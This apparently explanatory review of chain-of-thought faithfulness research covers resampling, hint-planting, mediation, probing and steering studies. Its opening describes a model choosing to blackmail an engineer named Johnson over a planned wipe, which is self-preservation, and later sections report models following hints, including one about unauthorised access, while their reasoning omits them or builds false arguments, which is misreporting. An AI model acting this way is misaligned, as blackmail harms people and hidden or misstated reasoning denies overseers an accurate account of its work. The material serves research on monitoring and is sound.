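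The planning result is partly circular, because a sentence proposing to threaten Johnson is close to being the decision itself, and a trace without such a proposal is unlikely to end in blackmail. The self-preservation result is more informative, because the labelling rules counted a plan that stressed survival as self-preservation, which should, if anything, have raised that category's importance. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate.

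Macar and colleagues call this a null finding, but they don't rule out self-preservation as a driver of the blackmail. They note that their method can't detect what the model represents internally. The prompt also keeps the motive available. It instructs the model to consider what its situation implies for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails announcing the wipe stay in place whatever the researcher removes from the trace. The experiment shows that the model can choose blackmail without writing about survival, but not whether the prospect of being wiped affects that choice.

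Stated reasons have more influence in some other settings. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of models that write that they are probably being tested. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that such statements had limited causal effect on benchmark behaviour in models with public weights, but Aranguri and Bloom found that they raised the rate at which Kimi K2.5 refused requests on a safety benchmark. The blackmail result therefore shouldn't be generalised to the claim that stated motives have no effect on what a model does.

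### Handwritten and resampled insertions

Researchers can also use the same resampling to add an idea to a trace. Macar and colleagues call an insertion on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced it from the preceding text, and off-policy otherwise. They wanted to know whether inserting sentences that express doubt, ethical concern, a pause or an alternative would deter the model from blackmail or, in a related scenario, from whistleblowing.

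The researchers wrote some of the off-policy sentences themselves and took the rest from other models and from the same model's traces in other contexts. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate a batch of candidates at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning. They did this at the five positions in each trace with the highest counterfactual importance, and random positions gave similar results.

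The off-policy sentences usually had little effect on the final outcome. The on-policy ones had larger and more consistent effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. Macar and colleagues suggest that off-policy text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites it.

The team also recorded how the model responded in the text just after each insertion. The table gives the share of insertions that the model ignored and the share that changed its plan. In the remaining cases, it acknowledged the insertion but continued as before.

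| Setting | Handwritten: ignored, changed plan | Resampled: ignored, changed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 24.5%, 64.7% | 11.4%, 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | 14.0%, 78.5% | 7.1%, 87.4% |
| Mathematics | 9.2%, 64.7% | 32.3%, 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the two kinds of insertion changed the immediate plan almost equally often, so the advantage of resampling is mainly in the final outcome. In mathematics, the immediate effects were reversed. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

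*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that models resist planted reasoning. The researchers gave models reasoning that favoured the option they normally reject, on harmless questions such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time, and in about half of those cases it did not identify the planted text as foreign when asked. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models noticed the tampering, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

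That casts some doubt on the idea that authorship itself matters. A language model has no record, apart from the text, of having chosen a sentence. If a researcher types the exact sentence the model would have sampled, the possible continuations and their probabilities are the same. The advantage of resampled sentences must therefore come from their wording and how well they fit the context. The examples in *Thought Branches* support this. One handwritten insertion, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could go almost anywhere. A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", comes directly after a far-fetched idea about using Johnson's passcode and gives the model a specific reason to try something else.

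Off-policy text can also have a large effect on the answer when it contains a decision. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence at the start of the trace giving a reason to leave out a particular name. That name appeared in over 99% of answers without the sentence, and adding it lowered the rate by 56 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model and the reason. *Thought Editing* reports that inserted text reduced blackmail by DeepSeek-R1 more than resampling did. So handwritten edits aren't weak in general, but a small effect from one is poor evidence that the idea it expresses doesn't matter.

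### Cost, sample size and the similarity threshold

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of that length requires about 14,400 continuations. If these average half the length of the full trace, they total roughly 30 million tokens, not counting the repeated rounds needed to measure resilience. Macar and colleagues accept that this makes the method better suited to offline analysis than to monitoring models in use.

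In another experiment, they saved compute by using many traces and resampling only once from each sentence. Qwen3-8B read eight résumés under four different names and decided whether to offer an interview. They generated 500 traces for each combination of résumé and name, then pooled sentences with similar meanings. Stating that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the rate of "yes" by 1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the résumé. "Therefore, the answer is no" almost always preceded a rejection but had very little effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer.

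Filtering can reduce even 100 continuations to a small sample. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten dissimilar replacements remain. The stricter measure discards even more continuations, especially for the ideas that return most often. Small samples also inflate the divergence. If a yes-or-no outcome is split evenly and the sentence has no effect, comparing 10 continuations with 100 still gives an average divergence of about 0.05, compared with 0.01 when both samples contain 100. Some of the measured importance of planning sentences could therefore come from how often their ideas return after removal.

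The threshold sets how similar two sentences must be to count as the same idea. If it is low, loosely related sentences count as returns of the removed one, which raises the resilience score and leaves fewer continuations to analyse. If it is high, paraphrases count as new ideas, and removal looks easier than it is. The median is a convenient compromise but has no special connection to meaning, since half the replacements in a dataset would fall below it even if nearly all of them were paraphrases. The score also depends on the best match anywhere in the new text, so a sentence removed near the start of a long trace is more likely to be matched by accident than one near the end, because more text follows it.

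Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, don't use the threshold. They criticise the divergence because it doesn't show whether a sentence moved the model towards its answer or away from it, and because shifts among irrelevant answers can increase it. They instead measure a step's advantage, which is the probability of reaching the original final answer with the step minus the probability without it. In the invented example, the advantage is 80% minus 70%, or 10 percentage points.

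Steps that matter are rare by this measure. When Qwen3-1.7B answered mathematics problems with its reasoning mode off, only about 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 10 points. Other language models were poor at identifying these steps from the text, and even specially trained ones did badly on correct answers. A reader probably can't spot the decisive sentences by looking for the ones that sound important.

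Du and colleagues acknowledge that a necessary step can have zero advantage. This happens when the model would work out the intermediate result stated in that step in every continuation. Such a step might have a very high resilience score, so it's useful to have both measures.

### Where a returning idea comes from

When an idea keeps returning after its sentence is removed, that sentence can't have been its only source. In the blackmail scenario, the prompt is an obvious candidate, since it still contains the emails about the affair and the wipe, and the model can work out the same threat from them again. The remaining trace may also imply the idea. Or the model may have formed the idea before the cut without writing it down, in which case it would be in the hidden states behind the remaining text. If the unwritten idea was already influencing the answer, it was a hidden concept.

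If the idea reappears, it can't be a leftover of the deleted sentence, because information moves only forward through the trace and the sentence's hidden states were removed with its text. It remains uncertain whether the model had already worked out the idea by the time of the cut or works it out afresh each time, since both would produce the same resilience score.

The prompt seems to largely determine whether a model will write that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that Aranguri measured how likely models were to write this and found a signal before they had generated any reasoning. This doesn't show whether the model is already using the thought at that stage or is only likely to write it later.

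Telling these possibilities apart requires a second intervention. A researcher could delete the emails about the affair and see whether the plan still returns, or leave the emails in place and ablate an internal feature that represents leverage. If ablating that feature stopped the plan from returning, but deleting the emails or ablating comparable features did not, the model's internal concept of leverage would help regenerate the plan.

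A low resilience score is no easier to interpret, because an idea can influence the answer without appearing in the text, as the unmentioned hints did in the same study. If the model never writes about survival and still threatens Johnson, either the motive is irrelevant or it affects the answer without being written down. Macar and colleagues lean towards the first explanation, partly because models usually have to write out their goals and conclusions when reasoning about a complex scenario. That argument seems stronger for the plan, which takes several steps to work out, than for a motive that the model could represent as a single concept.

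## Planting a hint and measuring how much of its effect passes through the trace

In the blackmail scenario, nobody knows whether something missing from the trace influenced the model, or what it might be. Researchers can remove that uncertainty by planting a hint in the prompt, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C, and asking the same question with and without it. If the hint makes the model much more likely to answer C, they know one cause of that answer and can check whether the trace mentions it.

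### How often models mention a hint they followed

The best-known results come from April 2025, when Anthropic tested its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. Some hints were neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a tag in the question's metadata that gave the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a note that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the correct option. When a model used a hint, its trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude and 39% for R1. For the group of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left the hint out were substantially longer than the ones that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

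Training on harder problems helped only a little. When the team rewarded Claude for solving difficult mathematics and coding tasks, it mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of exam questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

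Newer measurements are higher, though not directly comparable. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a randomly chosen wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted option, which happened 10,276 times with the five kinds of hint that added text. Each condition was run only once, so some of these switches may be due to chance. Another language model then judged whether each trace relied on the hint. The share judged to do so ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference.

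R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge was more generous, and that the version of R1 might have changed. The comparison therefore isn't evidence that models have become more open about hints.

The results depend heavily on the judge. Young also ran a two-stage classifier that accepted any trace containing a telltale phrase, such as "the professor believes", and sent the rest to a panel of three language models.

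| Hint | Share of traces acknowledging it, single judge | Share acknowledging it, two-stage classifier |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader's expected answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion moves from second-lowest to highest. Nearly all the traces seem to refer to the professor, but in almost half of them the single judge wasn't convinced that the answer relied on the opinion. A trace can mention a hint without admitting that the model followed it, and a single percentage can hide which of the two a study counted. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young's companion paper, argues that faithfulness isn't an objective property of a model that such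 a percentage could capture. Its three classifiers disagreed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same cases, and on the professor hints some of them agreed barely more than chance would predict.

Readers who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn about the hint. A rough keyword search found references to it in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

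### Dividing the effect between the prompt and the trace

When a trace never mentions the hint, counting mentions can't show whether the hint nudged the reasoning or bypassed it and affected the answer directly. To separate these effects, researchers pair a prompt with a trace generated from a different prompt.

The method needs two traces for each question, one written with the hint in the prompt and one without. The researcher pairs each trace with each prompt and measures the probability of the hinted answer. Write this as p(*h*, *t*), where *h* is 1 if the hint is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't, and *t* is 1 if the model wrote the trace with the hint in view and 0 if it didn't. Averaged over many questions:

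- total effect = p(1, 1) − p(0, 0)
- direct effect = p(1, 0) − p(0, 0)
- indirect effect = p(0, 1) − p(0, 0)
- interaction = total effect − direct effect − indirect effect

The researcher measures the direct effect by adding the hint to the prompt but keeping the trace the model wrote without it. To measure the indirect effect, the researcher removes the hint from the prompt and gives the model the trace it wrote with the hint.

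Take the exam question again, with the supervisor's preference for C as the hint and these invented probabilities that the model answers C:

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Hint absent from the prompt | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Hint present in the prompt | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The total effect is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The direct effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.75, so the interaction is 0.70 − 0.75 = −0.05. This means the effects of the prompt and the trace overlap slightly.

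Because of the interaction, we can't give one exact share for the trace. If we start with no hint anywhere, switching to the hinted trace adds 0.45, or 64% of the total. If we start with the hint in both places, switching back to the plain trace removes 0.40, or 57%. When the interaction is small, the two figures are close and it hardly matters which one a study reports. They would be very far apart in the overdetermined case described earlier, where the trace and the hidden concept were each enough alone.

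The name "direct effect" is also slightly misleading. The model reads the fixed trace with the supervisor's opinion in its context, so the hidden states at the trace's positions can still encode the opinion and influence the answer. The direct effect therefore covers everything that doesn't depend on which words the trace contains. The indirect effect excludes this route through the hidden states, because the model recomputes them from a prompt without the hint, and only the trace's words can carry it. But a trace that includes "my supervisor prefers C" puts the hint back, so studies of unstated influence have to select traces that don't mention it.

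### Transplanting traces that omit the hint

In the experiment behind their term "nudged reasoning", Macar and colleagues used a version of the indirect condition, where a model that can't see the hint continues a trace written with it. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B answered each exam question 100 times with a professor's opinion in favour of a wrong option and 100 times without it. The team kept 40 questions on which the opinion raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then had the model finish that trace without the hint, 100 times from the end of each sentence.

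This gives the model a chance to recover. If the hint had produced obviously bad reasoning, a model that couldn't see the hint should have noticed the flaw and corrected it. Mostly it continued the reasoning instead, and its likelihood of giving the hinted answer grew over the whole trace. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* reanalysed 28 of the questions and found that the average rate of the hinted answer rose from 30% with no transplanted text to 99% with the full trace.

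The 99% isn't very informative, since a trace near its end often already includes the answer, which the model only has to repeat. The gradual rise before that point is better evidence, but the researchers chose traces that had ended on the hinted answer, and any trace that ends on C will probably lead a reader gradually towards C.

A control in the reanalysis supports this. Its author gave two smaller models the 14B model's hinted traces and, separately, traces it had written without a hint that led to the correct answer. Full hinted traces raised the rate at which R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave the hinted answer from 30% to 93%, and full correct traces raised its rate of correct answers from 33% to 91%. For Qwen3-1.7B, the increases were 47 points with hinted traces and 48 with correct ones. Qwen3 did not always give the answer the trace led to, whether hinted or correct, depending on which answer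 it had leaned towards beforehand.

The slow build-up seems to be how written reasoning normally leads a model to an answer, with or without a hint. The transplant shows that the words of a hinted trace can produce the hinted answer after the hint is removed. It doesn't measure the average indirect effect, because that would require a random sample of hinted traces, including those in which the model resisted the professor's hint. The evidence that the hint changes the reasoning is that the hinted answer was more common, and "Wait" less common, in hinted runs than in unhinted ones.

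### Nudge or rationalisation

According to Macar and colleagues, the hint makes each small choice in the trace slightly more likely to favour C. The reasoning is real but biased, so a monitor looking for a single lie may find none.

In the rival account, the model settles on C when it reads the hint and then writes an argument for it. Macar and colleagues concede that their findings partly fit this account. They prefer the first one partly because hints leave the model's response unchanged more than 80% of the time. A model that simply adopted the professor's answer would change its response more often.

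That argument has a gap, because a hint that fails on most questions could still determine the answer immediately on the few where it works. A trace written to justify C would also move an unhinted model towards C sentence by sentence, so the transplant can't show which of the two accounts is right.

The nudging account also has to explain why a model would leave out something that influenced it. One suggestion is that sentences appear in a trace because they help the model reach a correct answer, and repeating a professor's opinion usually doesn't. This could still be true even though Lanham and colleagues found in the early truncation tests that cutting the trace often left the answer unchanged. Their finding suggests that much of the text has no function, but a check can be worthwhile even if it rarely changes the answer. If double-checking corrects the answer on a few problems in a hundred,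 training will still favour it.

A harder objection is that, if only usefulness shaped the trace, the model would have no obvious reason to write a plausible argument from the facts of the question when the hint drives its answer. Perhaps it carries over a style it learned on problems that required careful argument. That guess is reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly.

Macar and colleagues' résumé experiment, described earlier, extends the idea to the candidate's name, an influence that doesn't point to an answer. They compared names that suggest a Black woman with names that suggest a white man. Sentences that were more common for one group tended to push the decision in the direction of the overall bias, although the correlation was weak (0.25). In a regression, the presence or absence of 16 kinds of sentence accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect on average, and the result was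 statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

That suggests that most of the bias passes through the written reasoning, even though such traces almost never mention race or gender. But the team estimated the 77.5% statistically, without swapping traces between names. If some of the 16 kinds of sentence merely announce a decision the model has already made, the figure is too high.

### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

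In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers are wrong to conclude that a trace is unfaithful because it omits the hint. A trace compresses a huge, distributed computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. They argue that such a trace may be incomplete, but what it does include may still reflect how the model reached its answer.

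The study tested three small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B) on science and general-knowledge questions, then repeated parts of the work with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares that marked the right option in worked examples and the suggested option in the question. In the small models, at least 80% of the traces that led to a switched answer didn't mention the hint, and almost none mentioned it when the hint was the metadata or the squares.

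The team then tested whether the traces that omitted the hint affected the answer. Replacing the whole trace with an ellipsis changed the answer in up to 61% of cases for Llama-3.2-3B and 72% for Qwen3-32B, both with black-square hints. With metadata hints, it changed only one of 659 answers from Llama-3.3-70B, which evidently didn't need its trace to follow the hint. In another test, the team trained a model to forget one reasoning step at a time, then asked it for an answer without a trace. For Llama-3.2-3B, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer in more than half of the cases they could test.

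These tests show that many of the traces, or the knowledge in them, affected the model's answers. The traces still may not give the real reasons, since an argument the model invented to support C can also affect its answer.

#### More traces, more mentions

The paper's most striking figure is that models mention the hint up to 90% of the time with a larger computing budget. The abstract attributes the earlier omissions to tight token limits, but the experiment didn't give the models longer traces. The team sampled 128 traces per question, kept the *n* that switched to the hinted answer, and counted the *c* that mentioned the hint. They then calculated the chance of finding at least one mention among *k* of them:

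faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. With the professor hint, Gemma reached nearly 0.9 at *k* = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. With the other hints, extra traces made little difference in the small models.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the rise indicates incompleteness, because a truly unfaithful model wouldn't mention the hint no matter how many traces they sampled. But this score can't fall as *k* grows, and it climbs steeply even if mentions are only occasional. Gemma's single most probable trace mentioned the professor in 246 of 1,427 switched answers on one question set, or 17%. If every sampled trace had that chance, 16 traces would include at least one mention 95% of the time. For metadata hints, the single-trace rate was 0.4%, which would rise to only 7% with 16 traces.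 Both the steep curve and the flat one are roughly what chance would produce from those single-trace rates.

The language model judge that looked for mentions of the hint was also unreliable. The error rates reported for 100 hand-labelled traces imply that 16 mentioned the hint, and that the judge found five of these and wrongly flagged nine others. If false alarms occurred at random, a set of 16 traces with no mention of the hint would produce at least one about 84% of the time. The very low rates for metadata suggest that the errors weren't spread so evenly, but the 90% figure should still be treated with caution. Someone monitoring a model normally sees one trace per answer, so the single-trace rate is the relevant one for them anyway.

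#### The indirect effect of a silent trace

The mediation results support the paper's position more strongly. Zaman and Srivastava measured the direct and indirect effects defined above in traces that didn't mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. It was often similar in size to the direct effect, though the direct effect was much larger for Gemma on two sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two sets.

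The direct effect was usually larger with metadata hints, which give the answer outright, while more of the effect went through the trace with the black squares, whose meaning the model has to infer. In Qwen3-32B, the indirect effect of metadata hints was negative, meaning that the trace written under the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed. If the model still chose the hinted answer with the hint present, it did so despite its written reasoning, which is close to the hint bypassing the trace entirely.

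A positive indirect effect doesn't rule out rationalisation. Suppose the model adopts C from the hint, makes up an argument for it and ends with "so the answer is C". Moving that trace to a prompt without the hint would make C much more likely, which would count as a large indirect effect. Removing explicit statements of the answer first, as Wang and Wei did in their truncation study, would make the test more convincing. Macar and colleagues' partial transplants are less exposed to this problem, because the hinted answer starts to become more likely well before the end of the trace.

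#### What a reader needs from a trace

The incompleteness argument is persuasive as a point about explanation in general. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* notes that people's explanations of their own decisions leave out many influences, and that listing them all could take an enormous number of words. If a trace gives three sound reasons for C and omits a fourth, calling the whole trace unfaithful seems too harsh.

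Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They argue that traces often diverge from the hidden computation behind an answer, and that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for interpreting a model in a way people can trust. Anthropic's reward experiment produced traces of this kind. The models often constructed false arguments for the wrong answer, and in some traces they switched from the right answer to the hinted one without giving a reason. Making such a trace longer wouldn't necessarily make it more accurate.

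Omitting the hint is also especially serious in these experiments because the researchers select cases in which adding it changed the answer. The hint is therefore the one factor that explains why the model said C when it would otherwise have said A. Similarly, a doctor who prescribes a drug because its maker paid them may list true medical reasons but leave out what the patient most needs to know when deciding whether to trust the prescription.

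Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving the hint out of a trace doesn't prove that the rest of the trace is false or has no effect on the answer, and the transplant results support this. But the omission still matters for monitoring, whatever we call it.

### How a planted hint differs from a model's own concept

A researcher can delete a planted hint from the prompt and leave the question intact, but usually can't do this with a concept the model forms by itself. If the question as a whole makes C seem plausible, no sentence can be deleted to remove that plausibility without changing the question. Every formula above requires a condition without the influence. Editing the prompt can't produce that condition here, so the researcher has to intervene on the model's hidden states.

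A concept can also form partway through the trace. The model might write two sentences about a patient's symptoms and begin to represent a particular disease, which then influences its next sentences without ever being named. The earlier text helps cause the concept and the concept helps cause the later text, so the two don't separate neatly into a route through the trace and a route around it.

It isn't clear which way this biases the results. Hints that name an option are easy to use without writing anything down, so models may omit them more often than they would omit a conclusion that takes several steps to reach. Anthropic similarly notes that the multiple-choice questions in its own study weren't hard enough to force the models to rely on their traces. On the other hand, "the professor thinks it's C" may be easier to put into words than a vague internal sense that C fits. Researchers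 have followed one hint inside a model, feature by feature, as the model worked backwards from the suggested answer, but they also knew in advance what to look for.

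## Reading the answer from hidden states before the trace states it

Even when the prompt has no hint to delete, researchers may be able to predict a model's answer from its hidden states before the answer appears in the trace. They test this with probes like the one Scalena and colleagues used to stop traces early.

### Training a probe on unfinished traces

To build a probe for four-option exam questions, a researcher runs the model on several thousand of them, stores the hidden states from each trace and records which option the model finally chose. The simplest probe multiplies a single hidden state by a grid of learned numbers, which gives one score per option. Training adjusts the numbers until the highest score usually matches the recorded choice. The researcher then tests the probe on new questions, giving it only the hidden states up to some point in the trace. If it predicts the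 choice accurately from the first three sentences, the hidden states already carry information about that choice, even if those sentences don't state it. A good probe also predicts the model's mistakes, because it is trained on the model's choices rather than the correct answers.

*Reasoning Theater* found that this simple design fails on long traces. On DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, a probe that read one token at a time was right 31.85% of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. An attention probe, which reads every token so far, was right 87.98% of the time. It computes:

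scores = *W*ᵥ*H* · softmax(*W*_q*H*)

*H* holds the hidden states of all tokens so far at one layer. *W*_q gives each token a weight, and softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. *W*ᵥ turns each token's hidden state into a score for each of the four options, and the probe takes a weighted sum of these scores across tokens. The probe can therefore rely on the few tokens that carry the information.

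The probe could be working out the answers itself rather than reading them from the hidden states. The team trained an identical probe on random labels, which scored 28.24%, and took this as evidence that the real probe only reads information already there. This control is weak because random labels contain nothing that could carry over to new questions, so the second probe would have failed whether or not the real one works out answers itself. A better argument is that the probe is too simple to work out the answers to many history or physics questions.

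### Three readings of the same trace

The study covered DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. The team tested the probes on 528 new MMLU questions and, without retraining, on 157 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond. At each point in a trace, they compared the probe with a forced answer and with a text monitor. The monitor, another language model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the partial trace and guessed the final answer. The team told it not to solve the question and to reply "N/A" unless the text leaned towards an option.

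On MMLU, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved together. The team measured the difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy, where zero means that both improved at the same rate. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was much weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

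*Reasoning Theater* calls reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing even though its answer can already be predicted with high confidence. One MMLU question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave over 90% to one option as soon as the prompt ended, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

The word "performative" suggests pretence, which the comparison can't establish. The monitor's instructions made it cautious about inferring an answer from the text, which explains part of the gap. A trace that sets out four options evenly before choosing one may also be ordinary exposition, or a check that seldom changes the answer.

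At the start of the trace, the probe predicted MMLU answers less accurately in smaller models distilled from R1. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models changed their answers less after writing a trace.

### Backtracking and early stopping

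A model that had settled on its answer and was only imitating deliberation might still write "wait" and appear to change course. To test this, the team had Gemini mark every point in a trace where the model backtracked, reported a sudden realisation or reconsidered something. They then picked out the 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

The confident traces contained 0.020 such moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The moments were therefore about twice as common in the less confident traces, which is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading.

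Reconsiderations in the trace also don't line up reliably with changes in the probe's output. In R1's MMLU traces, they were twice as common in the ten steps after a large shift as elsewhere, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the written change seemed to come before the shift. These patterns also depended on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count. Backtracking is therefore a fair sign that a trace contains real uncertainty, but it doesn't reliably show when the model's internal answer changes.

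Software can also use this probe's confidence to stop a trace early and take the probe's prediction as the answer. Stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 80% of tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy, but the paper reports the token saving as 30% in its abstract and 40% in its body.

The probe can be highly confident in a wrong answer. On a question about Python 3, it reached 90% for an option that fitted Python 2. The difference between the versions came up in the trace at step 38, and the probe's prediction changed along with the text. Stopping at 90% would have produced the wrong answer, so the rest of the trace can still matter after a strong early reading.

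### Predicting and pushing the answer before the first word

In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso probed the hidden state at the last token before the trace. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question and five instruction-tuned models, which had not gone through the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. The longer version, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, describes the probe. The team averaged the hidden states from questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The closer a new hidden state points to the resulting direction, the more likely the model is to answer "yes".

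They scored the probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | AUC before the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
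| Judging sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The answer is hardest to predict on tasks where the trace helps most. In the other four models, the AUC for logical deduction was only 0.69 to 0.78.

A model's answer can still change even when a probe predicts it almost perfectly. On anachronisms, the AUC was at least 0.988 in every model, yet giving the models a trace that argued for the wrong answer changed more than half of their answers. When the team replaced Gemma 2 9B's traces on the sports task with an ellipsis, 52% of its answers changed, despite an AUC of 0.956. The probe predicts the answer a model will give if its trace is left alone, which doesn't require the model to have already decided.

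To test whether the direction has a causal role, the team pushed the models towards the wrong answer on questions they had answered correctly. They did this by steering, which here meant adding a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at every token after the prompt. For comparison, they also steered with equal strength in random directions at right angles to the original.

Cox and colleagues report in their abstract that steering flipped the answer in over 50% of cases, but in the longer version they write only that it "often" did. A 50% flip rate would be unimpressive on its own, because a model reduced to guessing on yes-or-no questions changes half its answers, and the random pushes generally levelled off around that rate. The important result is the difference between steering and random pushes, which was clearest in the largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random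 pushes affected them less.

The team then used another language model to judge the traces that led to flipped answers. Sometimes the steered model invented a fact, which the team calls confabulation. For example, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that an implausible sports statement was plausible. In other traces the facts were right but the conclusion did not follow. In one, the model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that they were. In a random sample of 200 classified traces, 47 were confabulations, 40 had true premises with an unsupported conclusion, and 108 had false premises with an unsupported conclusion. The judge labelled the remaining five sound, presumably by mistake.

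In the Messi trace, the steering seems to have acted through the written reasoning, since the false premise supports the new answer. In the lime trace, it seems to have bypassed the reasoning. But the steering stayed on while the model wrote its answer, so it may just have made the word "no" more likely at the end. The team acknowledges this and suggests switching the steering off before the answer phrase. A large share of the traces were also incoherent, so many flips came with general damage to the reasoning.

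Another limitation is that steering rarely changed the answers of the reasoning model tested, although the probe had some success in predicting them.

### Step-by-step agreement in nine models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared hidden states and text at each step, using nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and seven sets of problems. Their main measure used the logit lens instead of a trained probe. The logit lens takes a hidden state from inside the network and converts it to token scores the way the model normally does after its last layer. They counted the model as internally committed if the correct answer's token received a probability above 0.3, and they counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it.

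The hidden state and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task called ProsQA to 91.6% for a distilled 7B model on MMLU-Pro. The average is hard to interpret because a step also counts as agreement when neither contains the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.9% agreement on GPQA-Diamond, although in a separate test on 40 of those questions it got none right until the team had it check its work.

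Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements into five overlapping categories, with 168,302 detections in total:

| Category | What the detector looks for | Share of detections |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | The answer's probability barely changes during a mismatched step | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability jumps with no change in the stated answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | The lens and the text disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
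| Silent error correction | A run of disagreement ends without an announced revision | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | The lens shows the answer at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

The team calls text "confabulated" when the model writes it after internally settling on an answer. This differs from the word's meaning in the Messi example and doesn't imply that the text is false. In a check of 1,704 of these steps, the committed answer never changed.

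The detector, however, only requires a mismatch and a flat probability, so it would also flag a step where the text already contained the correct answer and the lens probability stayed low. This probably happens often on MMLU-Pro, where the answer tended to appear in the text before it appeared in the lens. About 99% of the confabulated steps there came from traces with no premature convergence. The 1,704 checked steps are less than 2% of the category, so the 58% figure shouldn't be read as the share of mismatches in which the model's answer was already fixed.

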